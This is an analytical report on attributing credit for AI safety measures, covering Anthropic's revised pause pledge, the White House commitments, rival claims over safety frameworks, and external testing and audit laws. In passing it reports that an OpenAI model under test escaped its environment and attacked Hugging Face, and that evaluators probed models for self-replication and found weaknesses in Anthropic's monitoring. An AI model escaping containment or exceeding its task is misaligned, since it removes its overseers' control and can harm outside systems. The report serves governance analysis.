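One of Short and Toffel's two conditions can be met without the other. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the findings. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, these promises go little further than what leading developers had already said. President Trump had been saying he would do nothing to stifle AI, so the companies faced little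 explicit threat, which makes follow-through more likely. But the accord is voluntary and creates no government inspectors, which makes follow-through less likely.

### How the pledge to pause changed

A promise to stop developing a model is a hard test of the ladder because keeping it is expensive and outsiders can rarely see whether a company has kept it. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. It called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable feature in a submission about the policy. In a footnote to the original policy, Anthropic wrote that it would not treat the catastrophic risk from other companies' language models as a reason to relax its own protections, since that would encourage a "race to the bottom".

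In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 splits the promise into plans that Anthropic will pursue regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

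Conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix and apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better protection, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

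These cases leave out a competitor that is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for changing the policy, and it is probably the most likely one in a crowded industry. The appendix also depends on facts about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. An outsider could in principle have checked the 2023 promise by comparing Anthropic's models with its protections, but checking the new one requires knowing what Anthropic believes about other companies.

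The same revision strengthened other parts of the policy. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Reports that cover highly capable models and omit important information must go to at least one outside reviewer. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose the risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic has therefore weakened its commitment to stop while committing to explain more fully any decision to continue. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains the appendix on competitors.

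### The reasons companies gave

Anthropic mainly argues that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping. It says that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

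In its announcement, Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous, since models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not show that they were dangerous, and stronger models appeared before longer studies ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some planned protections might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND described as currently unattainable.

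Anthropic had already considered a version of the competitive argument in a 2023 footnote and rejected it. The company had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels, but by 2026 that expectation had changed. The argument is strongest if rivals would use a pause to overtake, and weaker if a pause would lead others to slow down too. Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise based on a forecast.

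The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" such pledges, and its reviewers described the changes as moving the goalposts.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. All four companies answered the institute's survey, so the finding does not simply penalize companies for not responding. But "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. The institute advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, while its advice to OpenAI and Meta does not mention pausing. The finding is therefore firmest for Anthropic, whose successive texts anyone can compare, and an analyst should compare the other companies' texts before dividing blame equally.

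One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's text is less permissive than that, since it requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks. But it does allow Anthropic to proceed while the absolute risk is high, which is the substance of Russell's complaint.

### Whether an untested pledge earns credit

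Anthropic's original promise lasted 29 months, and there is no public record that it forced a pause. Judged by what happened, its contribution to pausing is zero. Judged by what might have happened, it may have been worth something, as insurance is worth something to a person whose house never burns down:

value of a pledge = chance that its condition arises × (chance of a pause with the pledge − chance of a pause without it)

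As an invented example, if there was a 20% chance that Anthropic's models would outpace its protections, and the pledge raised the chance of a pause in that case from 30% to 60%, the pledge added 6 percentage points to the overall probability of a pause. The argument is about how likely that case was and how much the pledge changed the chance of a pause. Supporters of the pledge can point out that nobody knew in 2023 whether the models would outpace the protections. Sceptics can reply that the February revision shows the pledge would have done little to bind the company. If the pledge raised the chance of a pause only from 30% to 35%, it added 1 point.

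The sceptics' reply is strong for the higher levels, because Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. That is too harsh a reading of the text, because the 2023 policy said Anthropic would periodically update it. But a promise deserves little credit for restraint in the hardest cases if the company may rewrite it before they arise.

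The pledge has a better claim to credit for the work that made a pause unnecessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic says this pressure led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

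This is the company's own account, but it admits several failures in the same announcement, which makes the account somewhat more believable. Anthropic had also listed strong misuse prevention and automated detection among its level 3 measures 20 months earlier, so it did not invent the requirement to match what it had already built. Other developers later used similar filters, and Anthropic might have built its own without a pledge, perhaps more slowly. The pledge probably led Anthropic to build these filters sooner, but estimating how much sooner would require its internal schedules.

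### Pauses that no firm pledge required

Events in 2026 complicate the view that a weaker pledge means weaker practice. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment in an incident that breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. By November the company was also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

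OpenAI slowed down more than a year after loosening its written commitment in April 2025. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is close to the unilateral restraint that the companies had said they could not promise.

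It is harder to say whether OpenAI's safety framework deserves credit for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The threshold at least gave staff a reason to raise the alarm. But the incident might have been enough to cause a pause without any framework, in which case the pause was overdetermined. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework that month, so the rules may have followed the decision as much as they guided it.

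On the ladder, the pauses count as carried out, mainly because OpenAI says they were. Outsiders can see that a model has not been released, but not whether a training run has been paused. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead. A measure that uses that much computing is better evidence of commitment than a sentence in a policy, provided that someone outside the company can confirm the figure.

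Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the decision was independent of any safety incident. That statement rules out one explanation but does not establish that the company's policy caused the delay, so the delay can be credited to Anthropic but not yet to its policy.

### Practice that companies do not publish

A company may also do more than it says. It may keep security measures secret to avoid helping attackers, or hide a testing method from rivals. Lawyers wary of SB 53 may advise it to promise the minimum and do more in private. Cumming attributes the gap between the best and worst companies in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index partly to limited disclosure.

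Organizations other than the developer also put some safeguards into practice. Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 index, told Axios that its customers can run and modify its models themselves and build in the controls they need. This is evidence that customers can add controls, but not that they do. Customers who do add them deserve much of the credit, and Mistral deserves a share for making it possible.

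How much silence reveals depends on how likely the company would have been to speak. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a company has a safeguard, and that no company claims one it lacks. If the company publishes nothing, the probability falls as follows:

| Chance that a company with the safeguard would publish it | Probability that a silent company has it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 40% | 38% |
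| 10% | 47% |

If a company doesn't mention a feature it would advertise, such as parental controls, that is strong evidence that the feature doesn't exist. Its silence about how it guards its model weights is hardly evidence that they are unguarded, so an analyst should record "unknown" there, where a scorecard would record zero.

Adoption can then be reported as a range. If three of ten companies demonstrate a safeguard, one admits that it has none and six say nothing, between 30% and 90% of the companies have it. If each silent company has a 38% chance of having it, the best single estimate is about five of the ten. Anyone who credits a law with raising adoption from three companies to eight should check whether some of the five additional companies already had the safeguard and had only started to disclose it.

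A company that later reveals a hidden safeguard should get credit from the date its records support, not from the date it now claims. It should get little or no credit for influencing others while the safeguard was secret, because rivals can't copy what they don't know about unless departing staff bring them the idea. An announced pledge can influence others even if it never changes what the company itself does. For example, Anthropic's 2023 promise could encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies even if Anthropic never had to pause.

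A company can support a claim that it secretly uses a safeguard by showing the details to an outsider instead of publishing them. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, an outside reviewer of a heavily redacted risk report would see nearly the whole text, judge whether the redactions were reasonable and publish any disagreements. The reviewer could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. If a company has no such arrangement and offers no dated records, an analyst should leave the safeguard out of the main estimate and report separately how much the result would change if the claim were true.

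## How companies, governments and campaigners claim credit

Most actors want people to know about their safeguards, and many also want credit for them. Their statements are easy to find but hard to evaluate, because the actors benefit from being believed.

### Why actors claim credit

The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Congress* (1974), defined credit claiming as acting to make others believe that one is personally responsible for a government action they welcome. He argued that members of Congress seeking re-election do best by claiming credit for small local benefits. A member may get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with, since voters expect members to deliver dams. Hardly anyone would believe a member who claimed to have curbed inflation, because many others worked on it and voters cannot easily check who did what. Mayhew made an exception for small, well-informed audiences,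 such as interest groups that follow a committee's work.

Later evidence suggests that ordinary voters seldom hear such claims. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), which uses large surveys of constituents, reports that legislators' credit claims have no effect on their approval. Probably only 1–5% of constituents subscribe to their members' newsletters or follow them on social media. Claims about AI safeguards are probably also aimed mainly at a small audience of officials, journalists, customers and funders.

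People can make biased claims of credit without meaning to. Psychologists use the term self-serving attribution for people's tendency to explain their successes by their own efforts and their failures by circumstances. In a 1983 study of letters to shareholders in annual reports, James Bettman and Barton Weitz found that companies blamed bad results on external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they credited such causes for good results. The data did not show whether executives were protecting their image or sincerely linked good results to their plans and looked for other causes when results surprised them.

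Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 policy change fits this pattern. The company credited its policy with better filters and blamed rivals, politics and immature science for the weaker pledge to pause. The explanation could still be true, since Anthropic's rivals really were advancing, but one would expect roughly the same explanation whether or not it was.

Companies, officials and campaigners claim credit for different reasons. Companies want to look responsible and may hope to head off or soften new rules. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter article on the 2023 White House commitments, argues that calls for regulation gave companies ample incentive to accept voluntary limits while trying to shape future law. Officials want visible results, especially when they cannot pass a law. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House may have felt stymied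 by a split Congress, and that officials "want to look like they're doing something". Nonprofits must show funders that their grants achieved something, and litigants must justify years of expense to their supporters.

### "Secured" and "chosen" at the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight promises about testing, security and disclosure. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration said it had "secured" commitments that the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately". It used both terms again in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), when eight more companies signed that September. "Secured" credits the government and "chosen" credits the companies. The terms are compatible, because a company can choose to do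 what officials have pressed it to do. The policy tracker AGORA, whose entries nearly always name a government, labels this White House document as enacted by a private-sector company.

The companies acknowledged the government's role. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* describes the commitments as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes a process "coordinated by the White House". *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports months of back-and-forth that began in May. These accounts are good evidence that the administration organised the agreement and strongly influenced its text and timing. The companies were not quite disinterested, though, since any that hoped to influence later rules had a reason to be gracious.

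Whether the administration changed what companies did is a separate matter. White House officials admitted to Diamond that some companies had already enacted some of the commitments. The public record bears this out for most of them:

| Promise | Earlier practice | What was new in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Most of the seven ran internal tests, and OpenAI had used outside testers for GPT-4 | A promise from all seven to use outside testers |
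| Share safety information | Some contact with government, including security briefings | A promise to set up or join a forum |
| Protect model weights | Probably, since weights are trade secrets, but there is little public record | Unknown |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | OpenAI had paid for security bugs since April | Rewards that also cover unsafe behaviour by models |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | The C2PA standard, and Google's plan of 10 May | The same promise from all seven |
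| Publish reports on models | Model cards and system cards | A promise to cover every significant new release within scope |
| Research risks to society | Years of work, including the model card proposal | Little |
| Apply AI to major problems | Existing research and products | Little |

Old and new practices can have similar names but differ in what they cover. On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced rewards of $200 to $20,000 for people who found security flaws. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports that the programme excluded problems with the safety of the models themselves. The White House text of the commitments lists "unsafe behaviors" among the weaknesses that companies should reward people for reporting. OpenAI therefore had a bounty programme before the commitments, but it did not cover everything they described.

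The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of a promised practice that did not yet exist. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the announcement. Five days is too short to set up an industry body, so the companies must have planned it while the talks were under way. The White House had convened the chief executives of the same four companies in May. This fits the view that the administration prompted the forum, but the four were also leading developers with their own reasons to cooperate.

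The text of the agreement also limits the government's claim. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Anyone crediting the agreement with a safety test therefore has to show that, without the agreement, a company would have skipped or weakened the test on a later model.

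In its list of promises dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it "will continue" to test its systems before release and "will commit" to have experts independent of the product team test high-risk systems. Because the first promise is worded as an existing practice, an analyst can set it aside and look for evidence on the second.

Later statements blurred the difference between continuing a practice and starting one. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told MLex that publishing a model card with each major new system was something companies had "committed to and have lived up to". This is accurate but incomplete, because companies were already publishing such cards before they made the commitment.

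The companies that already had these practices would probably have kept most of them without the administration. The administration's strongest claim to credit is that it got seven rivals to accept the same list on the same day, including outside testing for all of them. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), a summary of a first-anniversary review, reports that testing and watermarking had increased but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies' compliance, suggest that signatories report after about six months on what they did for each promise, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway. These reports would still be the companies' own accounts, but they would be specific enough for others to dispute.

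### Rival claims about safety frameworks

METR and Anthropic both claim credit for helping to start frontier safety frameworks. METR wrote in March 2025 that the concept was "initially introduced by METR in 2023", when the group was called ARC Evals. In a statement for Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Anthropic wrote that it "was the first major AI company" to publish such a policy. The two claims are compatible, because METR's is about proposing the idea and Anthropic's is about adopting it first. Anthropic's statement also credited the idea to ARC Evals' parent organisation, describing the policies as "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center".

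An earlier document complicates METR's claim. On 8 March 2023, six months before ARC Evals published its proposal, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. Judging by public dates alone, Anthropic described the central idea first. But ARC Evals could have suggested it privately before March, and Anthropic twice credited others when it could have cited this passage.

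The two organisations may also mean different things by the concept. In 2023 ARC Evals cautioned that "different parties might mean different things by 'responsible scaling'", according to METR's page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained that people were conflating Anthropic's actual policy with an ideal version that ARC Evals' staff had in mind. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* reproduces his remark. The concept belongs to ARC Evals if it means the ideal, but if it means a policy that a company could run, Anthropic deserves part of the authorship, including for its scale of safety levels.

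The claims overlap most over the spread of frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic recalls hoping that its announcement "would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies", which it calls a "race to the top". This account of its motive is credible, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it published the policy because it wanted all frontier developers to have one. According to an unofficial summary of the 2026 post, Anthropic counts the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months as a success of its policy. But Anthropic's hope that others would adopt frameworks does not show that its policy caused them to, and METR could claim the same adoptions for its own proposal.

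### The ACLU and Clearview AI

Campaigners' claims need the same checks. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI under a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview sells face recognition built on billions of photographs from the internet. In May 2022 the ACLU announced a "big win" in the suit. In the settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database of faces, and a five-year ban on sales to any entity in Illinois, including the police.

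Clearview had already said it was stopping most of these sales. About three weeks before the ACLU sued, it told a federal court in a separate lawsuit that it was cancelling the accounts of all customers outside government and of every customer in Illinois. Clearview's lawyers said in 2022 that the settlement required no material change to its business. That remark also served the company's interests, but the 2020 court filing supports it.

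The ACLU therefore has a weak claim to have stopped the sales. The earlier plaintiffs and the journalists who had exposed the company that January have a better one. The ACLU has a strong claim to have made the restriction binding, since Clearview could otherwise have resumed sales to private customers at any time. Illinois's legislators also deserve some credit, because both sets of suits relied on the law they passed. The ACLU credited that law prominently in its announcement.

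### Rules for weighing a claim

Under Bayes' rule, a claim of credit is weak evidence if the actor would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of actors who caused a popular safeguard would claim credit for it, as would 70% of those who merely took part. A claim would then raise the probability that the actor caused the safeguard from 50% to only 56%. If a rival would concede the actor's role in 30% of cases where it was real and 3% where it was not, a concession would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. Analysts should therefore look first for statements that go against the speaker's interests.

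Statements about credit are most reliable when they go against the speaker's interest. For example, White House officials weakened their own announcement when they conceded that some companies already kept some of the promises. But an apparent admission can have another motive, and OpenAI may have had one when it thanked the attorneys general who were reviewing its restructuring.

Agreement from a rival claimant is nearly as good, if it really is a rival. Anthropic's crediting of ARC Evals counts for a lot because Anthropic could have claimed the idea itself. It would count for less if the two had agreed on how to describe their work, which is possible because they worked together. Silence from rivals is much weaker evidence, since they may not have noticed the claim or may not think it worth disputing.

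Timing matters because more people claim credit for a safeguard once it is popular. Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center in 2023, when only one company had a framework and nobody knew whether the idea would last. In 2025, after twelve companies had published frameworks, METR stated flatly that it had introduced the concept. METR's claim is believable mainly because of Anthropic's earlier credit. Early claims can still be wrong about a safeguard's effects, since nobody in 2023 could know what the frameworks would lead to.

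### Contribution analysis

Funders often have only an organisation's own report of its influence. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, proposed contribution analysis in 2001 as a structured way to test such a report when no controlled comparison is possible. It has six steps, applied here to the claim that Anthropic's policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs.

1. State the claim and what would count as a contribution. Here, it is that the two companies adopted frameworks sooner, or adopted stronger ones, because Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023.
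2. Set out how the influence was supposed to work, with its assumptions and the other causes that could have produced the same result. Rivals' staff would read the policy, and their leaders would not want to look less careful than Anthropic. But ARC Evals may have persuaded them directly, or governments may have pressed them.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link. Anthropic did publish first, and both companies followed. The texts show little sign of borrowing.
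4. Write the account and find its weakest point. The link between reading the policy and deciding to adopt one rests on almost nothing. There is also a strong rival explanation in the British government's request that autumn for companies' safety policies.
5. Look for evidence on that weak point. Dated drafts from OpenAI that cite Anthropic's policy would help, as would interviews with former staff.
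6. Revise the claim to fit. On the present evidence, Anthropic probably contributed by showing that a leading developer could adopt such a policy, but there is no basis for calling it the main cause.

Under Mayne's test, a claim is reasonable if the account is plausible, the organisation did what it planned, the expected chain of events took place, and the analyst has assessed the other influences. Anthropic's claim meets the first two conditions, but evidence is missing for the middle of the chain, and the British request remains a serious alternative explanation.

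The method is easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because an organisation can have contributed to something that would have happened without it. But it doesn't estimate an organisation's share of the credit or how much sooner a safeguard arrived because of its work, so a funder who wants to know about timing has to ask separately. Organisations also usually write the account themselves, so they can list only the rival causes that are easy to dismiss. METR and Anthropic could reasonably be asked to review each other's accounts, since each knows which causes the other has left out.

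## External testing of AI models: one attribution worked from start to finish

Outsiders now test many of the most capable AI models before release, and in late 2026 a few began checking the developers from inside. Companies, governments, legislators and nonprofits all have some claim to this change. An analyst can combine the methods for judging such claims into one procedure:

1. Describe the measure narrowly, and split it if different actors could be responsible for different parts.
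2. Date its five stages: proposal, first adoption, spread, legal duty and working practice.
3. List everyone who might have caused it, including actors that a tracker or scorecard would omit.
4. State the rival explanations, including events that nobody intended.
5. Write down the traces that each explanation should have left, then look for them.
6. Estimate how much later, weaker or narrower the measure would have been without each actor.
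7. Compare what people do with what they announced.
8. State each actor's part and the confidence in it in words, and mark the weak evidence.

The first four steps should come before the search for evidence, because METR and Anthropic publish so much about outside testing that someone who started with the documents would mostly find their work.

### Three safeguards under one name

"External testing" covers at least three safeguards. In voluntary testing, a developer lets an independent organisation test its models or examine its safety work without being legally required to. In government testing, a state body tests a model, usually before release. In a required audit, a developer must by law hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Each needs its own attribution because a nonprofit can persuade a company to accept testers but cannot compel it to accept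 an auditor.

| Stage | Voluntary testing | Government testing | Required audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Unclear, but in print by 2020 | By June 2023 | By 2024, in a California bill |
| First adoption | 2019, for GPT-2 | By June 2024, in Britain | None yet |
| Spread | From 2023 | From August 2024 | Possibly a one-off audit in New York |
| Legal duty | None, by definition | None in the United States | Illinois, signed in July 2026 |
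| Working practice | Evaluators inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Voluntary tests before release | Nothing to check before 2028 |

The candidate actors are the developers, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, the British and US governments, state legislators, and the advocacy groups that advise them. They also include company employees who probably argued for outside access and companies whose objections narrowed the laws, though both groups leave few public traces.

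### Voluntary testing before the summer of 2026

In 2019 OpenAI shared larger versions of GPT-2 with outside research groups, one of which studied extremism, before releasing them to the public. Miles Brundage of OpenAI and many co-authors recommended work on third-party auditing in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself.

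Those tests had serious limits. The team could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task, and it never had the released version, which was better at solving problems. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in December 2023, later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. This is good evidence, because METR had little reason to play down its own importance. OpenAI and Anthropic can claim credit for letting outsiders try some tests in 2023, but not for submitting to a check.

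Outsiders would have tested GPT-4 even without ARC Evals, since OpenAI had engaged more than 50 external experts to test it. ARC Evals' distinctive contribution was to test whether the model could replicate itself. Anthropic used the same idea six months later when it made that ability one of the triggers for stricter protections.

Evaluators gradually gained more access. According to METR, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review that METR published in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal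 monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

### Government testing

The British government has the best claim to have started government testing. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, the United States announced one of its own, and leading developers accepted that governments had a role in testing new models before release. By June 2024 the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

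On 29 August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Governments had already begun testing models before release, but the agreements brought in the government with the most power over the companies. The US government might have started such testing without Britain, because the White House had obtained promises of outside testing in July 2023. Without Britain, the first government test before release would therefore probably have been delayed by months rather than years.

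President Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May 2026 because he disliked the text of an order on testing frontier models, and signed a later version in June without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev is a commentator on his own blog, so the official text would be better evidence.

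Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release in April, is the most likely trigger for the order. The Future of Life Institute called Mythos a "wakeup call" in a statement published by Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, a day after the press reported that the White House was considering an order. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes the order as "seemingly in reaction to" the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Both are outsiders' inferences, and the institute was campaigning for regulation. Even if they are right, Anthropic's credit is hard to judge, because it both built the model that alarmed officials and disclosed the danger. The public record does not show who rewrote the order between May and June, so no leading actor can be established for the American framework.

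### The duty to be audited

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers' safety practices. From 1 January 2028, auditors will check whether each developer follows its published framework. The public will see redacted summaries, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full reports.

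Illinois's legislators deserve credit for the audit requirement, but probably not for the idea. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits, and SB 53 included an audit requirement until its drafters dropped it. The Secure AI Project was one of SB 53's sponsors. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* names "Secure AI", presumably the same group, as a supporter of the Illinois audit clause and as one of the parties whose concerns the later amendments addressed. The clause plausibly came to Illinois from California through a shared adviser, but only a comparison of the drafts could confirm this.

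The amendments also addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. They clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill throughout, which probably helped it pass the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Anthropic therefore helped pass the audit requirement and shape the terms of its own external audits. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, but CBS News does not report who asked for the delay.

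TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that legislators had checked whether enough firms could do the work and found both small specialists and large accounting firms. The evaluators who had spent years on voluntary tests may therefore deserve a small share of the credit for the legal duty, since a requirement that nobody could meet would have been easier to remove. Didech named no firms, so METR's part is a guess.

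Whether Illinois was first depends on whether the claim covers only yearly audits or any required audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law required a single independent audit when a developer grew large enough to be covered. An analyst should check this against the final statute, because New York's legislators cut the bill back before finalizing it. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice agree to use independent external evaluators in many cases, but signing is voluntary.

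Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither of California's two laws of September 2026 requires a developer to obtain an audit, though CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state give official credentials to independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who conducts audits needed for compliance with state law to register first. It also forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work.

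OpenAI announced its support for both bills on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An endorsement on signing day is weak evidence of influence, because the outcome was no longer in doubt. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to approve, since under one of the laws an audit can help a company limit its legal liability. The evidence best supports crediting the bills' two authors and the governor for setting standards that auditors in Illinois or elsewhere might later adopt.

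### What prompted the commitments of September 2026

Three days after Newsom signed those laws, Anthropic promised more than any of them required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to 12 September.

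The most obvious alternative to Anthropic's own initiative as an explanation is the run of incidents that summer, when AI agents under test reached real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. If these incidents were the cause, the evidence should look different than if the cause were a long-standing plan, an expected law or a wish to reassure investors.

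| Explanation | Traces it predicts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The summer incidents | Anthropic mentions them, and the offer covers the faults they exposed | Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons, and evaluators will report incidents and examine training |
| Long-standing plans | Earlier steps towards the same access | Staff interviews in 2025, then access to internal models and monitoring in early 2026 |
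| Expected law | Terms that match a pending duty | A poor match, since Illinois will require a yearly audit and not a permanent team |
| Anthropic's share listing | Timing close to the listing, and messages for investors | A confidential draft filing, with nothing that links it to the offer |

Amodei's explanation is moderately good evidence for the incidents' role. A chief executive benefits from pointing to a competitor's failure, but he also wrote that similar incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The terms also fit his explanation, because the attack happened during a test inside a company, and examining finished models just before release might have missed it.

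Anthropic supported outside testing before the incidents, so they did not give it the idea. In its statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, it asked governments to help third-party evaluators measure serious risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that, before the July attack, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His evidence at the time was Mythos. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them only at release was not enough.

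In September, Anthropic stopped waiting for a government to require access and offered it. The incidents explain this change better than the earlier essays do, but Amodei's other reason, that AI had begun to speed up its own development, dates from the same summer. Either might have been enough, and we can't separate their effects by timing.

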